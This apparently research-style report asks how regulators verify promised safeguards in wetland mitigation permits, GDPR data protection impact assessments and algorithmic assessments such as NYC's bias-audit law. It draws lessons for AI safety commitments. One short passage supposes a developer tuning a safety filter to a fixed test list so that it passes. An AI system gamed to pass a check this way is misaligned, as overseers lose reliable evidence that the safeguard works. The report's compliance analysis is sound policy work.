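The simplest improvement is to write conditions that someone can check. The National Research Council reports a comparison of 32 wetlands in Virginia, published in 1987, that found 86% compliance where the permit had specific conditions for creating the wetland and 44% where it didn't. Every project with a time limit in its permit complied, against 50% of those without one. The sample is small, and this wasn't an experiment. Officials who write precise permits may also be more likely to check on the work, which could itself raise compliance. But GAO's 2005 audit supports the view that specific conditions help, because it found that the Corps sometimes had no legal recourse when a permit failed to specify the mitigation.

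In 2008 the Corps and the EPA wrote this lesson into a national rule, which implemented the National Research Council's recommendations and set equivalent standards for every kind of wetland compensation (Morgan and Hough, 2015). Each project now needs a mitigation plan with performance standards, measurable or observable criteria for judging whether the site is achieving its ecological aims. For example, a standard may limit how much of the site invasive plants can cover.

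The before-and-after evidence on the rule covers only oversight. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026) reviewed 85 files in three districts, two of which had also been in the 2005 audit. Most files now contained at least one monitoring report, and inspections had become more common. In the St. Paul district, officials had inspected nearly all the sampled sites that permit holders were responsible for. Jacksonville still lacked the staff to check that every report had arrived. GAO warns that the findings can't be generalized to other districts, and it didn't measure whether the wetlands had improved. The rule may not explain all of the improvement in oversight, since St. Paul had set up a team around 2023 to look for missing reports and overdue inspections.

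Nearly all the files had measurable standards, as the rule requires, but in several, a standard in the mitigation plan had changed or disappeared by the time of the monitoring reports. Officials told GAO that drought or unusual starting conditions can make a standard unrealistic. Those are good reasons to change a standard openly, and officials from one district said they generally recorded such decisions in a memorandum. Without a record, an inspector who reads only the latest report may see that a site meets its targets and not know that the targets were changed.

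#### Mitigation banks

A mitigation bank is usually a private company that restores wetlands and sells credits for the ecological gains to developers who owe compensation. The bank signs an agreement with the Corps, secures the land and does the restoration. When a developer buys credits, legal responsibility for the mitigation passes to the bank.

A bank has no credits to sell until it can show results, which counters the usual loss of incentive after approval. In the Omaha district, officials inspect banks mainly when the owners ask them to release credits, so an owner who wants credits to sell has to expect an inspection. The Corps can also stop sales later. In July 2016, inspectors in the Jacksonville district found too many invasive plants at one bank, and the Corps suspended all its credit sales. The owner produced a plan and started clearing the plants, and the Corps lifted the suspension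 after another inspection that December.

The US system has moved towards this model. Since 2008, developers have generally had to buy bank credits where they are available. Levrel (2017) reports that the share of compensation carried out by permit holders fell from 59% in 2008 to 37.5% in 2014. The next choice after a bank is an in-lieu fee programme, run by a public body or charity. These programmes lack the bank's main incentive because they are paid before they restore the wetlands.

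Mitigation banks submit required reports more often than permit holders do, and they are inspected more often. In GAO's 2005 audit, 70% of the banks that had to submit monitoring reports had sent at least one, compared with 24% of permit holders. The Corps had inspected 36% of the banks and 15% of the permit holders' projects. In California, compliance with conditions on third-party mitigation averaged 99%, but a developer could often meet such a condition just by paying. These figures don't show whether banks produce better wetlands, and the Environmental Law Institute's *Ecological Effectiveness of Compensatory Mitigation* notes that nobody has used a consistent method to compare the ecological results of banks, in-lieu fee programmes and permit holders nationally.

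#### Contracts and site inspections

The Council on Environmental Quality's advice to write commitments into contracts makes sense, because construction crews work from a contract and a set of drawings and may never see the environmental impact statement. But the advice is expert opinion, not backed by a comparison of projects with and without such clauses.

Some indirect evidence supports it. Quigley and Harper found that the text and the scale drawings contradicted each other in 37% of the Canadian authorisations, usually because the department hadn't checked the developer's drawings against the agreed areas. Projects with more contradictions also caused more unauthorised environmental damage. On some of the English estates, contractors were mowing wildflower meadows every fortnight like lawns. A clause in the maintenance contract might have prevented that if someone had read it.

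Hong Kong's environmental permits for large projects commonly require the developer to hire a team to monitor construction and a separate "independent environmental checker" to audit that team. Support for this arrangement is also based on expert judgement. The developer pays the checker, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, found that this kind of payment distorted pollution reports.

The closest measured result also comes from Canada. In an analysis of 37 projects, those that the fisheries department had inspected in the field caused fewer additional incidents of damage. Inspections and contradictory paperwork together accounted for 41% of the variation between projects. Officials didn't choose the sites at random, so they may have visited the more cooperative developers. The finding supports site visits, but the inspectors worked for the regulator, so it doesn't show whether a private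 checker would do as well.

### What carries over to AI

The researchers in the English survey didn't need anyone's permission, because the plans were public and anyone can see from the road that a hedge is missing. They left out of the calculation any feature they couldn't see, such as bat boxes in a fenced-off strip of woodland. Outsiders couldn't see most of an AI company's safeguards, so a similar survey would cover only a small and unrepresentative part of its plan.

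For some AI safeguards, unlike for wetlands, outsiders can more easily test whether the measure works than whether it was carried out. A researcher can send a public chatbot a thousand dangerous requests in an afternoon and count how many it answers. If the chatbot refuses them all, the researcher still doesn't know whether the company installed the filter it promised, because the model might have refused without one. This matters if the company later changes the model and assumes that the filter will catch dangerous requests the new model would answer.

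Specific conditions and deadlines should help with AI for the same reason they helped in Virginia, but the choice of what to measure also matters. A developer that promises to block 95% of a fixed list of harmful requests may tune its filter to that list, much as builders flooded their sites to be sure of passing, leaving ponds. The Californian researchers could compare the results with natural wetlands, but an AI safeguard has to work against people who change their methods once they learn how it works, so its tests have to be updated too.

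The incentive behind mitigation banks could also apply to AI. A developer might have to show that its safeguards work before offering a model to more customers or giving it more powerful tools. However, the Corps can refuse to release a bank's credits, while under most safety frameworks the developer itself decides whether it has passed.

Records matter more for checking AI mitigations than for checking wetlands. Ambrose and colleagues couldn't find 172 of the permit files they wanted, but the wetlands may still be there to inspect. If an AI company deletes its logs, it may be impossible to tell later whether a filter was running on a particular day.

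## What regulators enforce in data protection impact assessments

The safeguards in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) are mostly software settings, contract terms and staff procedures, which outsiders can't see. A regulator has to obtain the DPIA and then look inside the organisation to find out whether the promised safeguards are in place. In the best-known cases, regulators objected to the DPIA itself or to the lack of one, and seldom checked the safeguards.

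### What Articles 35 and 36 require

Article 35 of the GDPR gives examples of high-risk processing that requires a DPIA, including using health data on a large scale, monitoring public places systematically, and making automated decisions with legal effects. Each national regulator must also publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, add nine criteria, such as large-scale processing and data about vulnerable people. Processing that meets two of them generally needs a DPIA. The UK kept these rules, with the same article numbers, after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), bases its guidance on the same guidelines, according to its *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026).

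A DPIA must list measures to address the risks, but Article 35 doesn't separately require the controller to carry them out. It only requires the controller to review for itself whether the processing follows the DPIA, where necessary and at least when the risk changes.

Under Article 36, a controller must consult the regulator before it starts any processing that would still carry a high risk after mitigation. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that period by six weeks, and can forbid the processing. A controller can avoid the consultation by listing enough measures to bring the risk down, much as a US agency can avoid an environmental impact statement by promising mitigation. If the controller then ignores those measures, the high risk remains and the regulator has not been told about it.

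The maximum fine for breaching Article 35 or 36 is €10 million or 2% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK, the fixed amount is £8.7 million. These limits double for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles. The ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026) gives the higher UK limit as £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

### How the safeguards become binding

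Other articles of the GDPR require safeguards whether or not a DPIA mentions them.

| Article | What the controller must do | A broken promise it could cover | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Follow basic principles, such as deleting data it no longer needs, and be able to prove it | A hospital keeps records that it promised to delete after two years | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| 25 | Build data protection into the system and its default settings | A school app shares pupils' profiles by default after promising to keep them private | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
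| 32 | Keep data secure and regularly test the protections | A company never encrypts the backups it promised to encrypt | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

Under these articles, a regulator has to show that the law required the safeguard, but not that the controller had promised it. In 2026, for example, the Danish regulator asked one of five school-photo companies to change how long it kept pupils' pictures. Goldschmieding (2026) reports in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* that the regulator saw no real business need to keep them beyond two or three years. It could reach that view without reading a DPIA. The ICO likewise fined the password manager LastPass £1.2 million after a hacker copied a backup database of customers' details. *ICO fines highlight failures in meeting public promises on data security* (2026), by the law firm RPC, concludes that regulators will test whether an organisation's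 safeguards match its public assurances.

Breaking a promise made in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) may not break the law. If a hospital promises to delete records after one year when the law would let it keep them for two, deleting them after two may break no rule. In a dispute over such a promise, the DPIA is mainly useful as evidence, which can be damaging because the controller itself wrote that the risk was high and that the measure would reduce it.

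A regulator can make a particular measure binding by ordering it, and ignoring the order is then a separate breach. In Denmark, that breach can bring a fine or up to six months in prison, according to *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), a decision by the country's data protection regulator, Datatilsynet.

### Missing, inadequate and ignored assessments

Decisions about DPIAs could involve a controller that never wrote one, wrote an inadequate one, or wrote an adequate one and ignored its measures.

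The ICO's two fines of February 2026 involved missing DPIAs. MediaLab, an American company, owns the image-sharing site Imgur, whose terms let children under 13 use it with parental supervision. MediaLab checked nobody's age and had no way of obtaining parents' consent. In 2024 it told the ICO it didn't think Imgur needed a DPIA, given the kind of information the site collected. In May 2025 it said it was writing one. By August it expected to withdraw Imgur from the UK before finishing the DPIA, and in October it sent the ICO one about the decision to block UK users. The ICO found this document irrelevant to the four years Imgur had been handling children's data.

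The ICO fined MediaLab £247,590, including £82,215 for the missing DPIA. Both that part and the part for unlawfully processing children's data were 37% lower than the ICO had first proposed. The ICO took into account that MediaLab had accepted its findings and had promised to fix the problems if Imgur returned to the UK. MediaLab therefore got credit for mitigation measures that nobody could yet verify, including age checks, a DPIA focused on children, and consultation under Article 36 if high risks remained.

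Reddit's fine was much larger, at £14,472,500. According to the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026), the company had no robust way to check users' ages and carried out no DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) describes the ICO's approach to the missing DPIAs as consistent across the two cases. Reddit has appealed to a tribunal, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026).

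Three other British cases concerned inadequate DPIAs. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force that had scanned crowds with live facial recognition. The force had written its DPIA on the basis that it wasn't infringing anyone's right to privacy. The court found that it was, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, so the DPIA had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed. The court applied the UK's parallel rules for law enforcement, which require a similar assessment.

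In 2024 the ICO issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office over a pilot scheme that put GPS tags on migrants. The Home Office had a DPIA, but the ICO found that it hadn't properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking would be. The ICO's inquiry into Snap's chatbot, My AI, began with a similar complaint, that Snap hadn't properly assessed the risks to children. It ended without a penalty after Snap revised its DPIA and showed the ICO that it had put suitable safeguards in place. This is one of the few cases where the regulator considered the implementation of safeguards as well as the DPIA itself.

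Poor assessments also seem common where regulators have checked for them. In 2025 Norway's regulator, also called Datatilsynet, inspected schools' digital learning tools in 50 municipalities and found that hundreds of tools had not been assessed well enough before schools started using them.

None of the British decisions punished a controller for writing an adequate DPIA and then ignoring its measures. This supports the hypothesis that such decisions are the rarest kind, but a handful of prominent cases can't establish how rare they are. It also doesn't show that controllers usually keep their promises, because a regulator that discovers an ignored safeguard has little reason to cite Article 35 when Articles 5, 25 and 32 cover the failure more directly. LastPass would probably have received the same fine whether or not it had promised better backup security in a DPIA.

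A better test would be to take a random sample of DPIAs and check each promised measure in the system itself, as Quigley and Harper did with fish habitat in Canada. The closest any of these regulators came to a decision about ignored measures was a warning to 51 Danish municipalities in January 2026, after a dispute of more than six years.

### Google Chromebooks in Danish schools

In 2019 a father in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen, complained that his child's school had set up a YouTube account for the child. The municipality reported the matter to the Danish regulator in 2020, according to *KL*, published by DK Nyt, a news service for local government. The municipality's schools used Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's operating system, and Google Workspace for Education, a package of online tools. In September 2021 the regulator ordered the municipality to assess the risks.

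In July 2022 the regulator found that the municipality's assessment had overlooked specific risks, and that its contract allowed Google to send data to countries without adequate protection when providing technical support. It banned the use of Workspace until the municipality had carried out an adequate impact assessment and brought the processing into line with the GDPR, as the EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) reports. The municipality sent more material in August. The regulator reviewed it and kept the ban because the municipality still hadn't reduced the high risks to pupils, according to the law firm NJORD's *Kort om Chromebooksagen*. Another law firm, Horten, reports in *Chromebook-sagen* that teachers went back to blackboards, books and pencils.

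The regulator suspended the ban on 8 September, eight weeks after imposing it. By then the municipality had acknowledged the legal problems and begun consulting the regulator under Article 36. In place of the ban, the regulator issued four orders with a deadline of 3 November:

1. Change the contract so that it made clear when Google was acting for the municipality and when it was using data for its own purposes.
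2. Map the flows of data through every layer of the technology.
3. Update the DPIA to cover all the risks found, and consult the regulator about any further high risks that the municipality couldn't reduce.
4. Produce a timetable for correcting anything still unlawful at the deadline.

The regulator soon gave the same orders to 52 other municipalities. KL, the national association of municipalities, answered for all of them. KL sent documents on the day of the deadline but then repeatedly asked for more time to add to them. The regulator received the complete answer, with 32 annexes, on 30 June 2023, nearly eight months late. Schools could keep using the products in the meantime.

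The mapping revealed that schools were passing some pupils' data to Google without a basis in Danish law, which a promise of better security couldn't fix. Datatilsynet decided in January 2024 that schools could lawfully share data that Google used to provide its services and keep them secure, but not data it used to improve its products, measure the performance of its operating system and browser, or develop new features. The regulator gave the municipalities until 1 March to explain how they would comply and until 1 August to do so. It also rejected the excuse that the product was a standard one from a dominant supplier.

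In June 2024 Google agreed to stop using pupils' data for the disputed purposes. Allan Frank, a lawyer and security specialist at the regulator, told DK Nyt that the municipalities also needed sensible ways of checking whether Google kept to the contract. Later that year the regulator accepted that the municipalities had complied with its January order. According to DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024), the contracts still needed to be clearer, each municipality still had to switch off services that sent data to countries with inadequate protection, and the regulator had yet to decide about Google's subcontractors.

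The regulator returned to the issue of those subcontractors in January 2026 and issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities. Goldschmieding reports that it also warned the municipalities they would probably be breaking the law if they hadn't configured the software as KL had specified. Those settings were a mitigation measure because they prevented Google from using data in ways the schools had no right to allow. The regulator did not find that any particular municipality had left the settings unchanged.

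Because of the repeated checks, Google changed what it did with pupils' data, and 53 municipalities learned where that data went. The regulator complained that this should have happened before anyone bought the product, which would have avoided the dispute. The ban shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool that schools depend on. It got the municipality to cooperate, but after the regulator suspended the ban, the municipalities missed deadlines without losing access to the software.

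### Microsoft 365 at the European Commission

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces a separate data protection law that applies to the EU's own institutions. In May 2021 it opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 to check whether the Commission had acted on the EDPS's earlier recommendations about Microsoft products.

The EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) explains that the Commission's contract didn't adequately specify what personal data Microsoft could collect or why. The Commission had also failed to ensure proper protection for data leaving Europe. Because these findings concerned the processing and the contract rather than a DPIA, the case falls outside the three groups of DPIA decisions. The EDPS gave the Commission nine months, until 9 December 2024, to correct the problems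 and show that it had done so. From that date, the Commission also had to suspend data transfers to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries that the EU hadn't recognised as protecting data adequately.

The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, as heise online's *Microsoft 365* (2024) reported. The Commission nevertheless sent a compliance report three days before the deadline. The EDPS asked for clarifications, and after seven more months of meetings and contract changes it closed the case in July 2025. The closure letter, by Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, lists what had changed:

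- The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes for using them, and had given Microsoft and its subcontractors binding instructions.
- The amended contract named the countries to which data could go. Microsoft had also finished a project to keep more European customers' data within Europe, and had committed to basing more of the relevant staff and data centres there.
- For data processed in Europe, only EU or national law could require Microsoft to disclose it or stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request.

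The Commission offered the new terms to other EU institutions that use the same contract, so one investigation could benefit many customers.

The result is an imperfect test of follow-through. Wiewiórowski relied on documents from the Commission and credited measures that were "implemented or scheduled", so part of the remedy had yet to be carried out when the case closed. Some transfers to countries without recognised protection had also taken place after the suspension date. He accepted evidence that these were few and exceptional, and that a public-interest exception could justify them. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) adds that the closure covers only the provisions the EDPS had examined.

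Critics doubt that a contract can keep European data from the US government. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* (2025) points out that a Microsoft executive had told a French inquiry under oath, weeks earlier, that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French approval. His testimony doesn't show that the Commission's data had reached them, but it identifies a way Microsoft might fail to keep its contractual promise, and no one could tell from the contract whether that had happened.

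### The Dutch government as a buyer

The Dutch government has enforced similar changes as a customer. Its negotiating unit for large software suppliers, SLM Rijk, commissioned a DPIA of Microsoft Office in 2018. Testers examined the data the programs sent to Microsoft and found that Office was collecting information about how civil servants used it, without properly informing them. Microsoft agreed to restrict its use of this data, gave administrators a setting to reduce collection, and provided a tool for viewing what the programs sent.

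SLM Rijk then had the testers repeat their work. In 2019 they found that the changes had dealt with the high risks in the desktop programs, but that high risks remained in the mobile and browser versions. A regulator reading only the new contract could have missed that difference. Techzine's *Privacy authority bans Google Workspace in Danish municipalities* reports that SLM Rijk used the same approach with Google in the summer of 2021, negotiating alongside SURF, an association that buys technology for Dutch education.

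Of the Danish, EU and Dutch cases, the Dutch one has the strongest verification, because the testers measured what the software did. The Dutch approach also depends on bargaining power. A national government can afford technical tests and can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a single school can't realistically do either.

### Unpublished assessments and unfined public bodies

The GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish their DPIAs, and few do. Patients or pupils therefore can't tell what an organisation promised, so they can't complain if it breaks the promise. The guidelines endorsed by the EDPB encourage controllers to publish at least a summary, but state that a full DPIA may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Those concerns justify withholding some of the security section, but not a list of the controller's other measures with a date for each.

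Regulators can also demand the full document, but they need a reason to ask. The ICO identified social media as a high-risk sector for children in May 2021, but it did not write to MediaLab about the lack of age checks on Imgur until August 2024, almost three years after the company bought the site.

Another objection is that public bodies, which run some of the most intrusive systems, have little to fear from fines. The GDPR lets each EU country decide whether its regulator may fine them at all. Regulators do fine them, though. The law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Public Sector & Education* (2026) counts 327 fines across 27 countries, totalling just over €37 million. The average is about €113,000, a small sum for a large city. Reykjavík was fined 2 million Icelandic krónur, or less than €15,000, for its schools' use of Google Workspace, according to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA*. The most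 common reason for the fines CMS counted was the lack of a legal basis, with 123 cases, but that category doesn't show whether the body had a DPIA or followed it.

Since 2022, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has avoided most fines on public bodies. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner at the time, argued that a fine takes money from public services and so punishes the people whose data the body mishandled. The ICO instead mainly uses public reprimands and enforcement notices, and reserves fines for the most serious cases, such as in 2024, when the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published details of its entire workforce.

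Edwards makes a good argument against large fines, but without them follow-up checks matter more. A council that expects no fine has little reason to act on a reprimand unless someone later checks whether it did. The Danish regulator got Google to change its practices without fining any of the municipalities, but only by issuing orders, setting deadlines and examining the results.

### Reform in the EU and the UK

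The UK has kept the duty to carry out DPIAs. A bill from the previous Conservative government would have replaced them with a lighter assessment, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left Article 35 largely unchanged, and the ICO relied on that article in both of its February 2026 fines.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EU-wide lists would replace the national lists of processing that does or doesn't need a DPIA, and the EDPB would prepare a common template and method. A common template could make promised measures easier to compare and check. But the proposal wouldn't require controllers to publish their DPIAs or have an outside party verify that they had carried out the measures.

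## Detecting non-compliance with algorithmic assessments and bias audits

Canada's federal departments must publish their algorithmic impact assessments, so people affected by a system can read what the department promised. They can't easily find out whether another system should have had an assessment but never got one. A US federal rule on risky AI systems and a New York City law on hiring software have the same weakness. In all three cases, the organisation using a system makes the first, and often the only, decision about whether the rule covers it.

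### Canada's impact levels and peer review

Canada's directive makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for its algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also makes that official responsible for applying the safeguards for the system's impact level, and for updating the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

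Carrying out the required safeguards does not lower a system's level. The Government of Canada explains that a department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. So a department can't add a human reviewer and treat the system as low-risk without recording new answers. Comparing old and new answers takes some care because the questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in an earlier version to 65 and 41 now.

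From level II upwards, experts must also review the system. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch, according to a draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on peer review*. The reviewers may come from a university, a charity, a private company or an advisory board, but the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also allows experts from federal institutions, so a peer review is not always a third-party audit. Because the review takes place before launch, reviewers can judge whether the planned safeguards make sense but not whether staff will still be using them a year later.

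In its third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed requiring departments to publish assessments and complete peer reviews before a system goes live. Both requirements are now in force and fixed a gap in the directive. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, listed the directive's scope and the periodic review of assessments among the other challenges.

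The published assessments can't provide a compliance rate because they show how many systems departments assessed, but not how many they should have assessed. If a citizen finds no algorithmic impact assessment for the software that handled her benefit claim, the software may fall outside the directive, or the department may have ignored the directive. The Secretariat publishes guidance on scope, but departments use it to decide which of their own systems the directive covers.

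### The US federal deadline of April 2026

The US rule has a stronger sanction, at least on paper, because a federal agency must stop using its riskiest AI systems if it doesn't apply a set of minimum practices to them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, first set out such practices in 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum covered AI that affects people's rights or safety.

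In 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, but kept many of the practices. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memorandum merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or similar interests. The agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it, build in fail-safes, and give people a way to appeal.

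An agency that doesn't want to apply a practice has two alternatives to switching the system off. It can ask its own chief AI officer for a waiver, for example on the grounds that compliance would seriously impede a critical operation. The agency must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly. Or it can decide that the system isn't high-impact. Many AI tools for hiring count as high-impact by default. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), explains that an agency can override this presumption if the tool doesn't fit OMB's definition. An official must then notify the chief AI officer in writing, so the record goes to someone within the same agency.

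The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies was 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the inventories of AI systems that agencies must publish.

| Agency | What the agency reported or its inventory showed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
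| Labor | One high-impact use; any use that fell short paused or discontinued |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| State | One high-impact use retired; no information on an appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use not yet fully compliant |
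| Energy | Two deployed uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs withdrew a few systems and filled in nine compliance fields for each of the 90 it kept. But these entries are the agency's own statements, and nobody outside it has confirmed that the testing or training took place.

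Relabelling is harder to judge. The two uses the Energy Department relabelled were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant probably isn't the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the original label may have been overcautious. But the new label also removed the obligation to apply the minimum practices, and an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether correcting the label or avoiding that obligation mattered more.

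FedScoop found very few agencies using waivers. One was the Energy Department, which had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The inventory lists that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver. Agencies must disclose and justify waivers, so they have little reason to request one if they can relabel a system as not high-impact instead.

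The most serious gap was the missing update from Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, which may explain the missing update. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected that excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Without the update, the public had no way to check whether the department had followed the practices for one of the government's most intrusive AI systems, though its absence doesn't prove that the department skipped them.

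### New York City's bias audit law

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool", software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

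At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city. The notice has to name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and allow the candidate to request another selection process. The employer doesn't have to grant that request unless another law requires it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.84. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with it by publishing the figure, although the employer may be breaking other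 laws.

The first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Each day of using a tool without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give notice.

All these duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and a written test 30% each. The other weights all three equally. The law covers the first company but not the second, even though the program may treat applicants the same way at both. The weights are internal to each company, and the second doesn't have to tell anyone that it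 considers itself exempt.

### What an employer's silence can mean

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested which audit reports and notices a job seeker could find. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

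It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, but an employer may have had several reasons for posting nothing:

- It may have been exempt, because it used no such tool or had decided that its tool fell outside the definition.
- It may have complied out of sight, for example by emailing its notices or putting the audit on an obscure page.
- It may have been in breach, because it had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or had decided to keep a completed audit to itself.

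Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer is obeying the law or breaking it. Researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had posted an audit. The table shows that the compliance rate could vary widely, depending on how many of the 267 were using a tool that the law covers.

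| Employers using a covered tool | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 14 of 267 (5%) | 100% |
| 67 of 267 (25%) | 21% |
| 134 of 267 (50%) | 10% |
| All 267 | 5% |

Even the first row is based on the assumption that every employer that posted an audit was required to have one. At least one employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That employer was complying, but its website would have looked the same as an evader's. The 26 chose to reply, so they may not be typical, and most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

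Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, continued the search for another year. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 audit reports by November 2024, some posted by software vendors. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report the researchers cite. The gap suggests that many employers have not published audits, but it doesn't show how many are breaking the rules, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

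A missing renewal is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the absence of any audit, because an employer that published an audit in 2023 had probably concluded that the law covered it. The researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Even so, an employer with no matching report may have stopped using the tool or moved the page. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, erasing the record of the earlier report.

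### What a published audit can leave out

An employer can also publish an audit that reveals little about its own hiring. The rules let employers pool their data if they use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. If an employer lacks enough real data, the auditor can use test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

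Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to be in one group, and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9, which looks acceptable. Now suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their race. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be about 1.27.

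Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for every audit that reported the number of missing people. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. This is unlikely because it would require every missing applicant to be in the same group. When the researchers spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% could still fall below 0.8. These audits may comply fully with Local Law 144, which requires the auditor to report how many people are missing but not to estimate how much they could change the ratios.

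### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. One test covered 32 companies whose audits researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found online. DCWP had reviewed these companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential violations.

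Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement. One company could account for several of the potential violations, and nobody has yet established how many would hold up in a full investigation.

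The difference between one and 17 nevertheless suggests that the city's reviewers missed a lot. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that, when deciding about possible violations, they neither used their formal review workbook nor asked the city's technology office for help, although both were available. DCWP had also not followed up on its few enforcement actions to see whether employers had fixed the problems.

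The 32 companies had all published something, so they were probably among the city's more conscientious employers. The Comptroller's test therefore provides considerable evidence about the quality of the city's reviews, but almost none about employers that had published nothing.

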